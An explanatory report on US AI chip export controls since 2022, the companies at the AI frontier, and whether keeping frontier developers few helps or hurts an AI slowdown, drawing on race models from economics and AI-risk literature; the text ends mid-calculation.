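# Chip export controls and the number of actors at the AI frontier

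## AI chips, export controls and the companies at the frontier

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Successive administrations have justified the restrictions on grounds of national security. Some supporters also argue that if rivals abroad cannot get the chips, frontier developers, the companies able to build AI models at or near the best capability of the day, will stay few and in one country. A single government could then regulate them, and they could more easily agree among themselves to slow down. Critics reply that a handful of closely matched companies may race each other harder.

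### Why frontier models need so much compute

A large AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training sets those numbers. The model predicts the next fragment of a text (a token), a program measures the error, and every parameter receives a small correction. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic at six operations per parameter per token:

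operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the disputes of 2025 and 2026, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, though in practice developers get perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a single H200 would take about 475 years, and 10,000 working together would take a little over two weeks. The largest training runs require many times more operations than this example.

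Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. The main training run uses only part of it. Developers also run experiments to decide what to train, train models further on graded tasks, and serve the finished model to users, which takes chips for as long as people use it. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the International Energy Agency put capital spending by five large technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise by a further 75 per cent in 2026.

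Besides chips, an AI developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Unlike these, chips are physical goods from very few suppliers, and customs officers can stop them at a border.

### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading AI chips. It reported that its data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026. The company owns no chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes its chips, as well as those of Nvidia's competitor AMD and of Google, which designs AI chips for its own use.

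TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines use light of a very short wavelength to print circuit patterns on silicon, which makes it possible to fit more, smaller transistors on each chip. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to ship any of these machines to China, and Chinese manufacturers work with older lithography equipment. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, and SMIC makes them.

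An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Nearly all of it comes from three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. ABC News reported in December 2026 that this memory was in short supply and that chip factories and packaging plants were struggling to keep up with demand.

Newcomers find it hard to enter at any of these stages. A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and learning to run one profitably takes years. Nvidia also benefits because many AI programmers write for its software.

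### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that forbids a sale abroad or makes it depend on a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for AI chips. An exporter must check whether the chip is on the control list, and then whether the destination, the buyer or the intended use triggers a licence requirement. If one does, the exporter applies for a licence, and BIS decides under a published review policy. The policy may be a presumption of denial, under which an applicant should expect a refusal, or case-by-case review, under which BIS weighs each application against set conditions.

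Whether a chip is on the list depends mainly on a performance threshold. The usual measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by the bit length puts chips that calculate at different precisions on one scale. The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area, so that a seller cannot avoid the rule by offering several small chips in place of a big one.

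TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but US law covers them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule subjects a foreign-made item to US export regulations if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories everywhere use US design software and US machines, so the rule covers practically every leading AI chip, including chips that no American company designed or sold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended this approach to chipmaking equipment.

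Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries, in any country, of companies headquartered in China. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent time on chips that it could not lawfully buy, for example in a Malaysian data centre. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, because no hardware or code changed hands.

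### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of the current rules on 7 October 2022. It restricted chipmaking tools and required a licence to send China any chip that reached a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips for the Chinese market that had the same processing power but slower connections. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) covered these chips by dropping the connection test and adding one for performance density. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about half the threshold TPP but fast memory, making it better suited to running models than to training them.

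In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, would have sorted all countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips, and it added a control on the parameters of some AI models. Chip companies and allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though most of the text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

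The administration halted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and let them resume three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, officials announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of the proceeds from chip sales to China. Fortune (2025) reported at the end of that month that a few Chinese customers had licences, but that Nvidia had booked no H20 revenue from China in the quarter and the government had published no regulation to put the payment into effect.

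After a summit with Xi Jinping in October 2025, President Trump announced in December that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The conditions in the Federal Register are detailed:

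- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that US customers receive.
- The exporter must show that the sale will not divert foundry capacity from chips for US users.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment before it leaves.

Chips from Taiwan must go through the United States for testing on their way to China, and the government collects its 25 per cent as a US import tariff.

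The most recent change, an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, tightened the rules again. An interim final rule is binding while the agency still collects comments. This one mainly targets the rental of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is the output of about 760 H200s, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. Centres that share workloads over a network count as one. Those already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

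The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-owned buyers. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers in these countries will pass chips on. The rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

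Two bills before Congress in 2026 would add to these rules. The Chip Security Act would require sellers to include a way to verify location in advanced chips, and to tell BIS when a chip is found somewhere it should not be. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which borrows from the procedure for arms sales, would give Congress notice of proposed chip licences for China and the power to block them. Senator Jim Banks got the act included in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' versions of the defence bill in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version and the Senate's had reached the Armed Services Committee.

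### What China can buy in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, US law allows the sale of H200-class chips to Chinese companies that have a licence. Licence applications for much faster chips still face a presumption of denial. These chips include Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H200's Hopper generation, and the newer Rubin systems that Nvidia has begun to ship.

BIS had licensed the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that applicants had sought, according to records a House committee released on 19 November. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 for the internet company Tencent and 75,000 for its competitor Alibaba.

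Far fewer chips have arrived. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on US technology. It let in the first deliveries in August, to Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

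On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales of these chips to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. It also reports that several Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. Most of those 600,000 chips cannot have been part of the quarter's sales, because $2.4 billion spread over them comes to $4,000 each, a fraction of the price of an H200.

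China also obtains chips outside the licensing system. At a hearing on 3 December, senators of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling and the company's sales to Megaspeed, a firm based in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### The frontier developers

The US companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest publicly available models at the end of 2026. Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), also in the United States, train very large models too. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and ByteDance. Their best models are some months behind the American ones. Several of these Chinese companies release open-weight models, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware can download the trained parameters and run or modify the model. The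 best-known European developer is Mistral, in France.

The cutoff for this list is partly a matter of choice, because a model that leads in programming may trail in mathematics or in handling images. Companies also keep their newest models to themselves for a time, so a ranking of public models shows where each developer stood weeks or months ago.

Compute is an incomplete measure of which companies are at the frontier. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with less compute, and distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives a follower part of the leader's capability cheaply. A list of the companies with the largest training runs would therefore differ from a list of those with the best models. The number of companies at the frontier depends just as much on the cut-off. Counting only developers whose models rank first in some major area leaves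 perhaps three companies, all American, while counting every developer within a year of the best adds Meta, xAI and a group of Chinese developers.

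## The case for keeping the frontier small, and the objection to it

The few-actors argument is the case for using export controls to keep frontier developers few and in one country. One of its aims is a slowdown, a deliberate reduction in the rate at which AI gains capability, short of a complete stop. The argument combines four claims:

1. Denying chips keeps some developers off the frontier.
2. The developers that remain are within reach of one country's law.
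3. Fewer developers can agree more easily among themselves.
4. A lead, meaning the months by which the best US models are ahead of the best from elsewhere, leaves room to slow down.

Each of these claims can be true without the others, and people accept some while rejecting others. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) do not believe export controls can stop frontier AI from spreading, but they think the United States can regulate AI at home without stifling competition. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a slowdown but not a small frontier. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he preferred several comparable companies in several countries to one company with an overwhelming lead.

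### Keeping rivals short of chips

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at lower cost, which raised doubts about whether the controls were working. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that falling costs did not weaken the case for controls. He estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about fourfold each year. Developers spend the savings on stronger models, so the frontier keeps requiring more chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to take millions of chips, most likely in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei argued that smugglers can hide a trade of that size but could hardly hide one of $10 billion or $100 billion.

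His fourfold figure offers a rough way to turn a shortage of chips into a delay. Suppose a follower knows the same methods as the leader but has only 1/R of the compute, and must wait for better methods to make up the difference. The time before it can match the leader's present model is then

delay in years = log R ÷ log 4

A developer with a tenfold disadvantage trails by about 20 months, and one with a twofold disadvantage by 6 months. Either can shorten the delay by buying more chips or by distillation. Even on generous assumptions, then, chip denial keeps a developer behind an advancing frontier but does not shut it out permanently.

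Critics doubt that it does even that. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, in part because smuggling has undermined them. Anthropic concedes the leaks but draws the opposite conclusion. In Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, the company attributes the closeness of Chinese models to talented researchers, smuggled chips, rented chips in overseas data centres and large-scale distillation of American models. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If the United States and its allies closed the loopholes, Anthropic argues, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. (The November 2026 rule on remote access has since addressed the rental of chips.)

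The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the one Anthropic prefers, a small number of US companies lead, and China doesn't have models as capable as their 2028 releases until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls because they hold back its competitors.

### One law for the companies that remain

Amodei's essay does not discuss slowing down, but he addressed the subject a few days later, in February 2025, when the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk asked how he could support export controls after warning about racing. He replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed". He argued that if the United States and China were level at every stage, both would have every reason to keep going. Anyone who proposed safety legislation in Washington would be told that China would jump ahead, and Amodei thought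 that objection was correct. With a lead, he said, the United States could exercise some caution: "Let's say we're two years ahead. Maybe we can spend six months."

He saw two ways to stay ahead, going faster or holding the other side back. Going faster leaves less time for care, and export controls reduce the need to go faster. He also called the plan a guess that might prove futile, and expected that the United States would need to speed up somewhat anyway.

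Amodei said that American companies have a way to coordinate that the two governments lack, because one law can bind all the companies. Each can then take precautions knowing that its competitors must do the same. This is the case for a limit on speed or risk that binds every frontier developer. He added that even the threat of legislation helps, because a company that behaves much worse than a careful competitor invites regulators to act.

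This argument depends much more on law than on the number of companies, and would work about as well for fifteen American companies as for three. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic offers much support for the separate idea that a few companies could reach an agreement without government backing. Congress would also have to pass the law before it restrained anyone.

### A lead to keep and a lead to spend

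Many supporters of export controls want a lead for its own sake. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan describes a race for "global dominance" and calls for removing regulatory barriers to AI development. Amodei's January essay also treats the lead mainly as an end. He wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a time. That lead might then become lasting, because AI systems can help build better ones. His main aim was to keep China from gaining military dominance.

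Others want a lead so that they can use it for safety research. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Nick Marsh, calls one version of this "burn the lead". The US government would build an advantage of at least a year, develop the most capable AI it could still control, and use the time to have those systems research how to make AI safe. The plan would also involve sabotaging AI projects that refused to cooperate, including Chinese ones. Marsh worries about escalation to war, and he ranks the plan well below an international agreement.

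How much safety measures would shorten the American lead depends on how strict they are. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, put the American advantage in compute at about tenfold, worth one to two years. He estimated that the safety laws then under discussion, together with the next round of likely demands, would add perhaps 2 per cent to the cost of training. That would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8, which by the formula above shortens the lead by less than a week. Amodei's six-month slowdown would use up a factor of two, equivalent to cutting the advantage from tenfold to fivefold. Alexander's figures support testing and disclosure rules, but they do not show that a slowdown would have a similarly small effect.

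The two groups of supporters agree on building the lead but disagree about using it to allow time for caution, because those who value the lead in itself see every month spent on caution as a loss. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the technology industry has used the threat of China to argue both for export controls and for less regulation. An earlier newsletter, Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, argued that the United States could keep its lead and still govern AI effectively. That may be true, but a larger lead does not by itself persuade opponents of regulation.

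Anthropic's 2026 paper says that a neck-and-neck race with Chinese companies would make safety measures less likely, and that a lead would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules. But it does not propose using any of the lead to slow down, and in the scenario it favours, the lead is still growing in 2028. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, four months after the paper appeared.

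### Why the remaining leaders might race harder

The tempo objection is that export controls make the remaining leaders race harder against one another. Tempo is the speed at which frontier developers advance capability and release models. Different critics have contributed different parts of the objection, and some of its premises come from supporters of the controls.

One of those premises is about where the chips go. Alexander compares selling chips to China with selling rockets to a rival during the space race, because the seller can't use the rockets it sells. He means this as a reason not to sell. But if the chips stay at home, American developers get them and can train larger models sooner. The roughly 880,000 chips that US officials had licensed for China by November 2026 would give five American developers another 176,000 each if divided equally. A ban has this effect only while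 supply limits how many chips developers can get, as it did in late 2026, when memory for AI chips was running short. When factories have spare capacity, a ban on sales to China mostly reduces the number of chips Nvidia sells.

The objection also concerns what the winner stands to gain. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay by the analyst Paul Triolo, criticises the belief that the first country to build human-level AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Triolo argues that once Washington and Beijing both believe this, neither can let the other get there first. Either might consider attacking the other's data centres, and Beijing might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips. The controls reinforce the belief because they signal that Washington regards the technology as decisive. The commercial prize could also grow. In Anthropic's favoured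 scenario, Chinese companies compete for few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies, which leaves most of the world market to the American leaders.

A lead that will soon expire also gives its holder a reason to hurry. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, and that the critical period would come by 2030. Anthropic warns that the opportunity to secure a lead may not last. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) say they think leads in AI disappear much faster, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Competitors learned from the release alone that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson also cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies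 used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

A company or government with a temporary lead in AI has reason to sprint if it expects AI to improve itself and so make that lead permanent. But if Arbel and Tokson are right that a leader who speeds up also speeds up its followers, sprinting gains little, and it is better to use the lead to work on safety while it lasts. They concede that self-improving AI could change this conclusion if the returns to self-improvement were exponential, but they doubt that they would be.

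The last part of the objection is that the American companies are also close competitors with one another. Arbel and Tokson observe that developers change places on the leaderboards every month. This is neck-and-neck competition, in which firms have nearly the same level of technology and a small advance wins the lead. Anthropic says in its own paper that when Chinese companies are close behind, developers in both countries feel more pressure to release models quickly and skip prudent safety measures. The same reasoning ought to apply to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic when they are close to one another, and removing China from the field would not change that.

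Proponents can answer that Congress can regulate these three companies but not DeepSeek. That argument works only if Congress acts. If it doesn't, much depends on whom the American companies are racing. A longer lead over China should slow them down if they are rushing because they fear China, but not if they mostly fear one another.

### Whether the controls spoil a deal with China

Any US lead over China would be temporary, so a lasting slowdown would probably need China's consent. Triolo argues that US policy has blocked progress towards an international system for AI safety, which cannot work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. US blacklists have made it harder for some leading Chinese organisations to attend international AI conferences. He recalls that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

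Effective Altruism Forum user alesziegler argues that China will not accept a permanently inferior position, so any agreement to stop or pause would have to set the same ceiling for both countries. The further ahead the United States is, the more it gives up by accepting that ceiling, and the harder the agreement is to defend at home. He tentatively suggests that this is why the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties came only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up.

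Proponents expect China to be more willing to negotiate if it is behind. Anthropic holds that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large advantage. A proposal from Kokotajlo's group relies on a similar motive. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the group wants the two countries to put nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect, and to raise a shared ceiling on capability together. China might agree partly because it is losing the race, and an enforced tie would improve its position.

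A simple calculation shows that both sides have a point. Assume that winning the race is worth 1, that both governments give the United States a probability p of winning, and that the added danger of racing lowers each government's expected payoff by c. An agreement that gives the United States a share s of the benefits is better than racing for the United States if s is above p − c, and better for China if s is below p + c.

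- With p = 0.5 and c = 0.1, any American share between 40 and 60 per cent suits both, so an equal deal is possible.
- If export controls raise p to 0.8, the range moves to between 70 and 90 per cent. China would now settle for much less, as the proponents expect, but Washington would refuse an equal deal, as alesziegler expects.
- If both governments come to see racing as far more dangerous, so that c = 0.4, any American share above 40 per cent suits both, and the equal deal is possible again.

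If China insists on equality, a larger American lead makes agreement harder unless both governments are seriously frightened. Amodei said something close to this in the ChinaTalk interview. He thought the case for danger was then far too weak to make two rival powers stop, and said people who wanted a pause should first produce better evidence. He was sceptical of talks but favoured trying them, and guessed that they might make things 10 per cent safer.

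Marsh reaches no verdict on export controls and reports that opinions within the AI Futures Project vary. Controls may help if the United States wants a deal and China is stalling, but they could make the United States less willing to sign if China is the one pushing for a deal. Easing the controls would not guarantee an agreement, and it would immediately give up part of the American advantage with no promise of anything in return.

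### Number, distance, jurisdiction and resources

Much of the dispute comes from treating four quantities as one. The forum post *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* lists three of them separately: how far behind China is, how much safer it would be to have fewer developers at the frontier, and how much it would help to have them in fewer jurisdictions. The tempo objection adds a fourth, the resources each developer commands.

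| Quantity | How to measure it | What chip denial might do |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Developers within a chosen distance of the best model | Lower it, if Chinese developers fall behind |
| Distance between actors | Months between one developer's best model and another's | Widen the gap between US and Chinese developers, with no direct effect on the gaps among US developers |
| Number of jurisdictions | Governments with authority over at least one frontier developer | Lower it to one, if only US developers remain |
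| Resources per actor | Chips or spending per developer | Raise it for US developers while chips are scarce |

The number of frontier companies, their resources, the number of jurisdictions they fall under, and the leader's margin over the rest can change independently. A merger of two American companies would reduce the number of actors and give the merged company more resources, but the number of jurisdictions would stay the same. If one American company pulled a year ahead of all the others, it would have more room to slow down without any help from export controls. Successful controls might produce three rich companies in one country, all within weeks of one another. Those companies would be easier to regulate than today's frontier companies, but until someone regulated them, they might well develop AI faster.

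### What the evidence could show

Data on AI development can most directly test whether denying developers chips keeps them off the frontier. Researchers can count chips, date model releases and compare models' scores. A gap between American and Chinese models does not prove that export controls work, because money, talent and distillation also affect it. Stronger evidence would be a gap that widened after the rules tightened and narrowed after they loosened, allowing for the months between buying chips and finishing a model.

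Whether one country's law reaches every frontier developer is largely a legal question. Statutes and court rulings establish what the US government may order, and its enforcement record shows what it actually does. If even one frontier developer were foreign, US law would not reach them all, however well the American companies complied.

Laboratory experiments are useful for studying whether fewer parties agree more easily because an experimenter can change the number of players and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with AI companies. But the sums at stake are small, and the players are usually volunteers with no shareholders to answer to. Other industries with few firms have real stakes, but they provide only a handful of cases, which differ from AI in many ways. Formal models can identify the conditions under which fewer competitors race faster or slower, but not which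 of those conditions hold in AI.

The claim that a lead leaves room to slow down depends on how long the lead is and whether companies would use it to slow down. Estimates of how quickly followers catch up can show how many months are available. Whether companies would use those months can be judged only from their conduct, and a delayed release is better evidence than a speech in favour of caution. If American developers speed up when Chinese models get close and ease off when those models fall behind, competition from China is setting their pace. If they respond mainly to one another's releases, a longer lead over China will do little to slow them down.

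## Models of how the number of racers affects risk

To model a race, a researcher writes down what each competitor wants and can do, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no competitor would gain by changing only its own choice. Solving the model again with more or fewer competitors, and everything else held fixed, shows the effect of the number of racers. That effect depends heavily on the assumptions, as economists found long before anyone applied such models to AI.

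### Patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, modelled identical firms competing for one invention. Each firm spends a lump sum at the start, and the more it spends, the better its chance of success in any later period. The first to succeed takes the whole prize. Loury found that every firm spends less when rivals join. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, changed one assumption, so that firms pay as they go and stop when somebody wins. They found that every firm then spends more when rivals join.

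The difference shows in each firm's expected earnings. Let V be the prize, x the firm's spending, h its chance of success per year, a its rivals' combined chance, and r the discount rate, which measures how much less a firm values money that comes later.

Lump sum: expected profit = V × h ÷ (a + h + r) − x

Pay as you go: expected profit = (V × h − x) ÷ (a + h + r)

A new rival raises the chance that another firm wins first. If firms pay a lump sum at the start, this shrinks each firm's expected prize without changing its cost, so firms spend less. If firms pay as they go, a new rival also shortens the race, so each firm expects to pay for less time. Delbono and Lambertini (2022), in *Innovation and product market concentration*, quote the economist Jennifer Reinganum's explanation that the net effect in this second case is to encourage spending.

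In the table's example, the discount rate is 10 per cent a year, and a firm must spend four times as much to double its chance of success.

| Firms | Lump sum per firm (share of prize) | Average wait for the invention | Pay as you go, per firm per year (share of prize) | Average wait for the invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.4% | 12.0 months | 24.2% | 8.6 months |
| 3 | 10.7% | 8.6 months | 32.8% | 4.9 months |
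| 4 | 9.0% | 7.1 months | 37.1% | 3.5 months |

AI developers pay both up front, for chips and buildings, and as they go, for salaries, electricity and rented computing capacity. The two models differ on how hard each firm tries, but in both, having more firms brings the invention forward. Either model therefore gives some support to the idea that having fewer firms would slow development.

Later models are less favourable to the few-actors argument. Marshall and Parra (2019), in *Innovation and Competition*, let firms sell products while they race for the next innovation. In their model, research is driven by the profit gap, the difference between the leader's profit and a follower's. If adding competitors widens the gap or leaves it unchanged, it always speeds up innovation. If adding competitors narrows the gap, removing some can speed up innovation, because leading becomes more valuable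 to the firms that stay.

Chinese AI companies give away models that are only months behind the best, which limits what any American company can charge. If those models disappeared and the leader gained most of the extra revenue, the profit gap between the leader and its followers would widen, and the remaining companies would have more reason to race. If the American followers gained as much as the leader, the gap would not widen.

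Delbono and Lambertini simulated the pay-as-you-go race with competing products and found that, as the number of firms grew, total research spending could rise, fall, or rise and then fall. When research was unproductive, spending was highest under monopoly. When research was productive and the winner gained a large advantage, spending kept rising with the number of firms. The second case seems closer to AI.

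### When haste costs safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which, unlike in a patent race, winning can lead to disaster. Much later work on AI races builds on this model. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

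A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is small, almost any team can win by dropping its precautions.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

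s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams, 67 per cent with three and 80 per cent with five.

Information changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take more precautions than weak ones, and a team with capability x chooses s = x ÷ (e × n − e + 1). If every team knows every capability, the best team needs only enough speed to stay out of reach of the second-best, and its safety is

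s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ is the difference in capability between those two. The next table gives the chance of disaster under these formulas for μ = 1 and a milder enmity of 0.5.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that does not know it is weak, or that a rival is close, has less reason to gamble. Extra teams raise the risk in all three columns, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, with μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. This happens because only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when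 there are more teams.

The formula for full information does not contain n, so more teams increase the danger only because the top two are then likely to be closer together. If American companies hold the first two places, removing every Chinese developer leaves Δ, and so the winner's safety, unchanged. Removing a Chinese developer in second place would increase both. Full information is the most realistic of the three cases because AI companies publish test scores for their models and so know roughly where they stand, although they keep their newest models private for a time.

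Reducing enmity can lower the risk more than removing a team. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied a pledge by all developers to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The pledge works like lower enmity because it makes losing the race less bad for a developer. With three fully informed teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.8, the chance of disaster is 69 per cent. Removing one team lowers it to 59 per cent. If instead all three pledge half the prize to causes that they consider 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster to 53 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues assumed equal enmity among all teams. If American companies fear a Chinese victory more than each other's, excluding Chinese developers would reduce both the number of teams and the average enmity.

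Some models give the number of racers only a minor role. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates developers who copy whichever behaviour pays best. Careless developers work faster than careful ones but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. In one set of simulations, where carelessness made developers 1.5 times as fast and carried a 60 per cent risk, careless developers took over when the prize was close and careful ones did when it was far away. When the prize was close, everyone would have been better off if all developers were careful once the risk passed 33 per cent, but carelessness still spread until the risk reached 78 per cent. Having several developers instead of two mainly changed that upper limit. By this account, a belief that decisive AI is a year away matters more than whether three or six companies are racing.

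### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides a budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises the firm's chance of building AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe. None of the models above lets a developer make this trade-off by moving chips and staff between speed and safety.

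In one model, when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the firms together put more of it into speed. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. While chips are scarce, the world's supply is close to a fixed pool, so this result fairly directly supports the argument for having few actors at the frontier.

The model also has a critical market size, below which each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI. With more firms, each expects to lose from it but races anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

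A rough calculation suggests where the critical size might lie. Let V be the value of winning, D what a firm loses in a catastrophe, and d the probability that AGI is catastrophic. With n equal firms, each expects (1 − d) × V ÷ n − d × D, which is zero when

n = (1 − d) × V ÷ (d × D)

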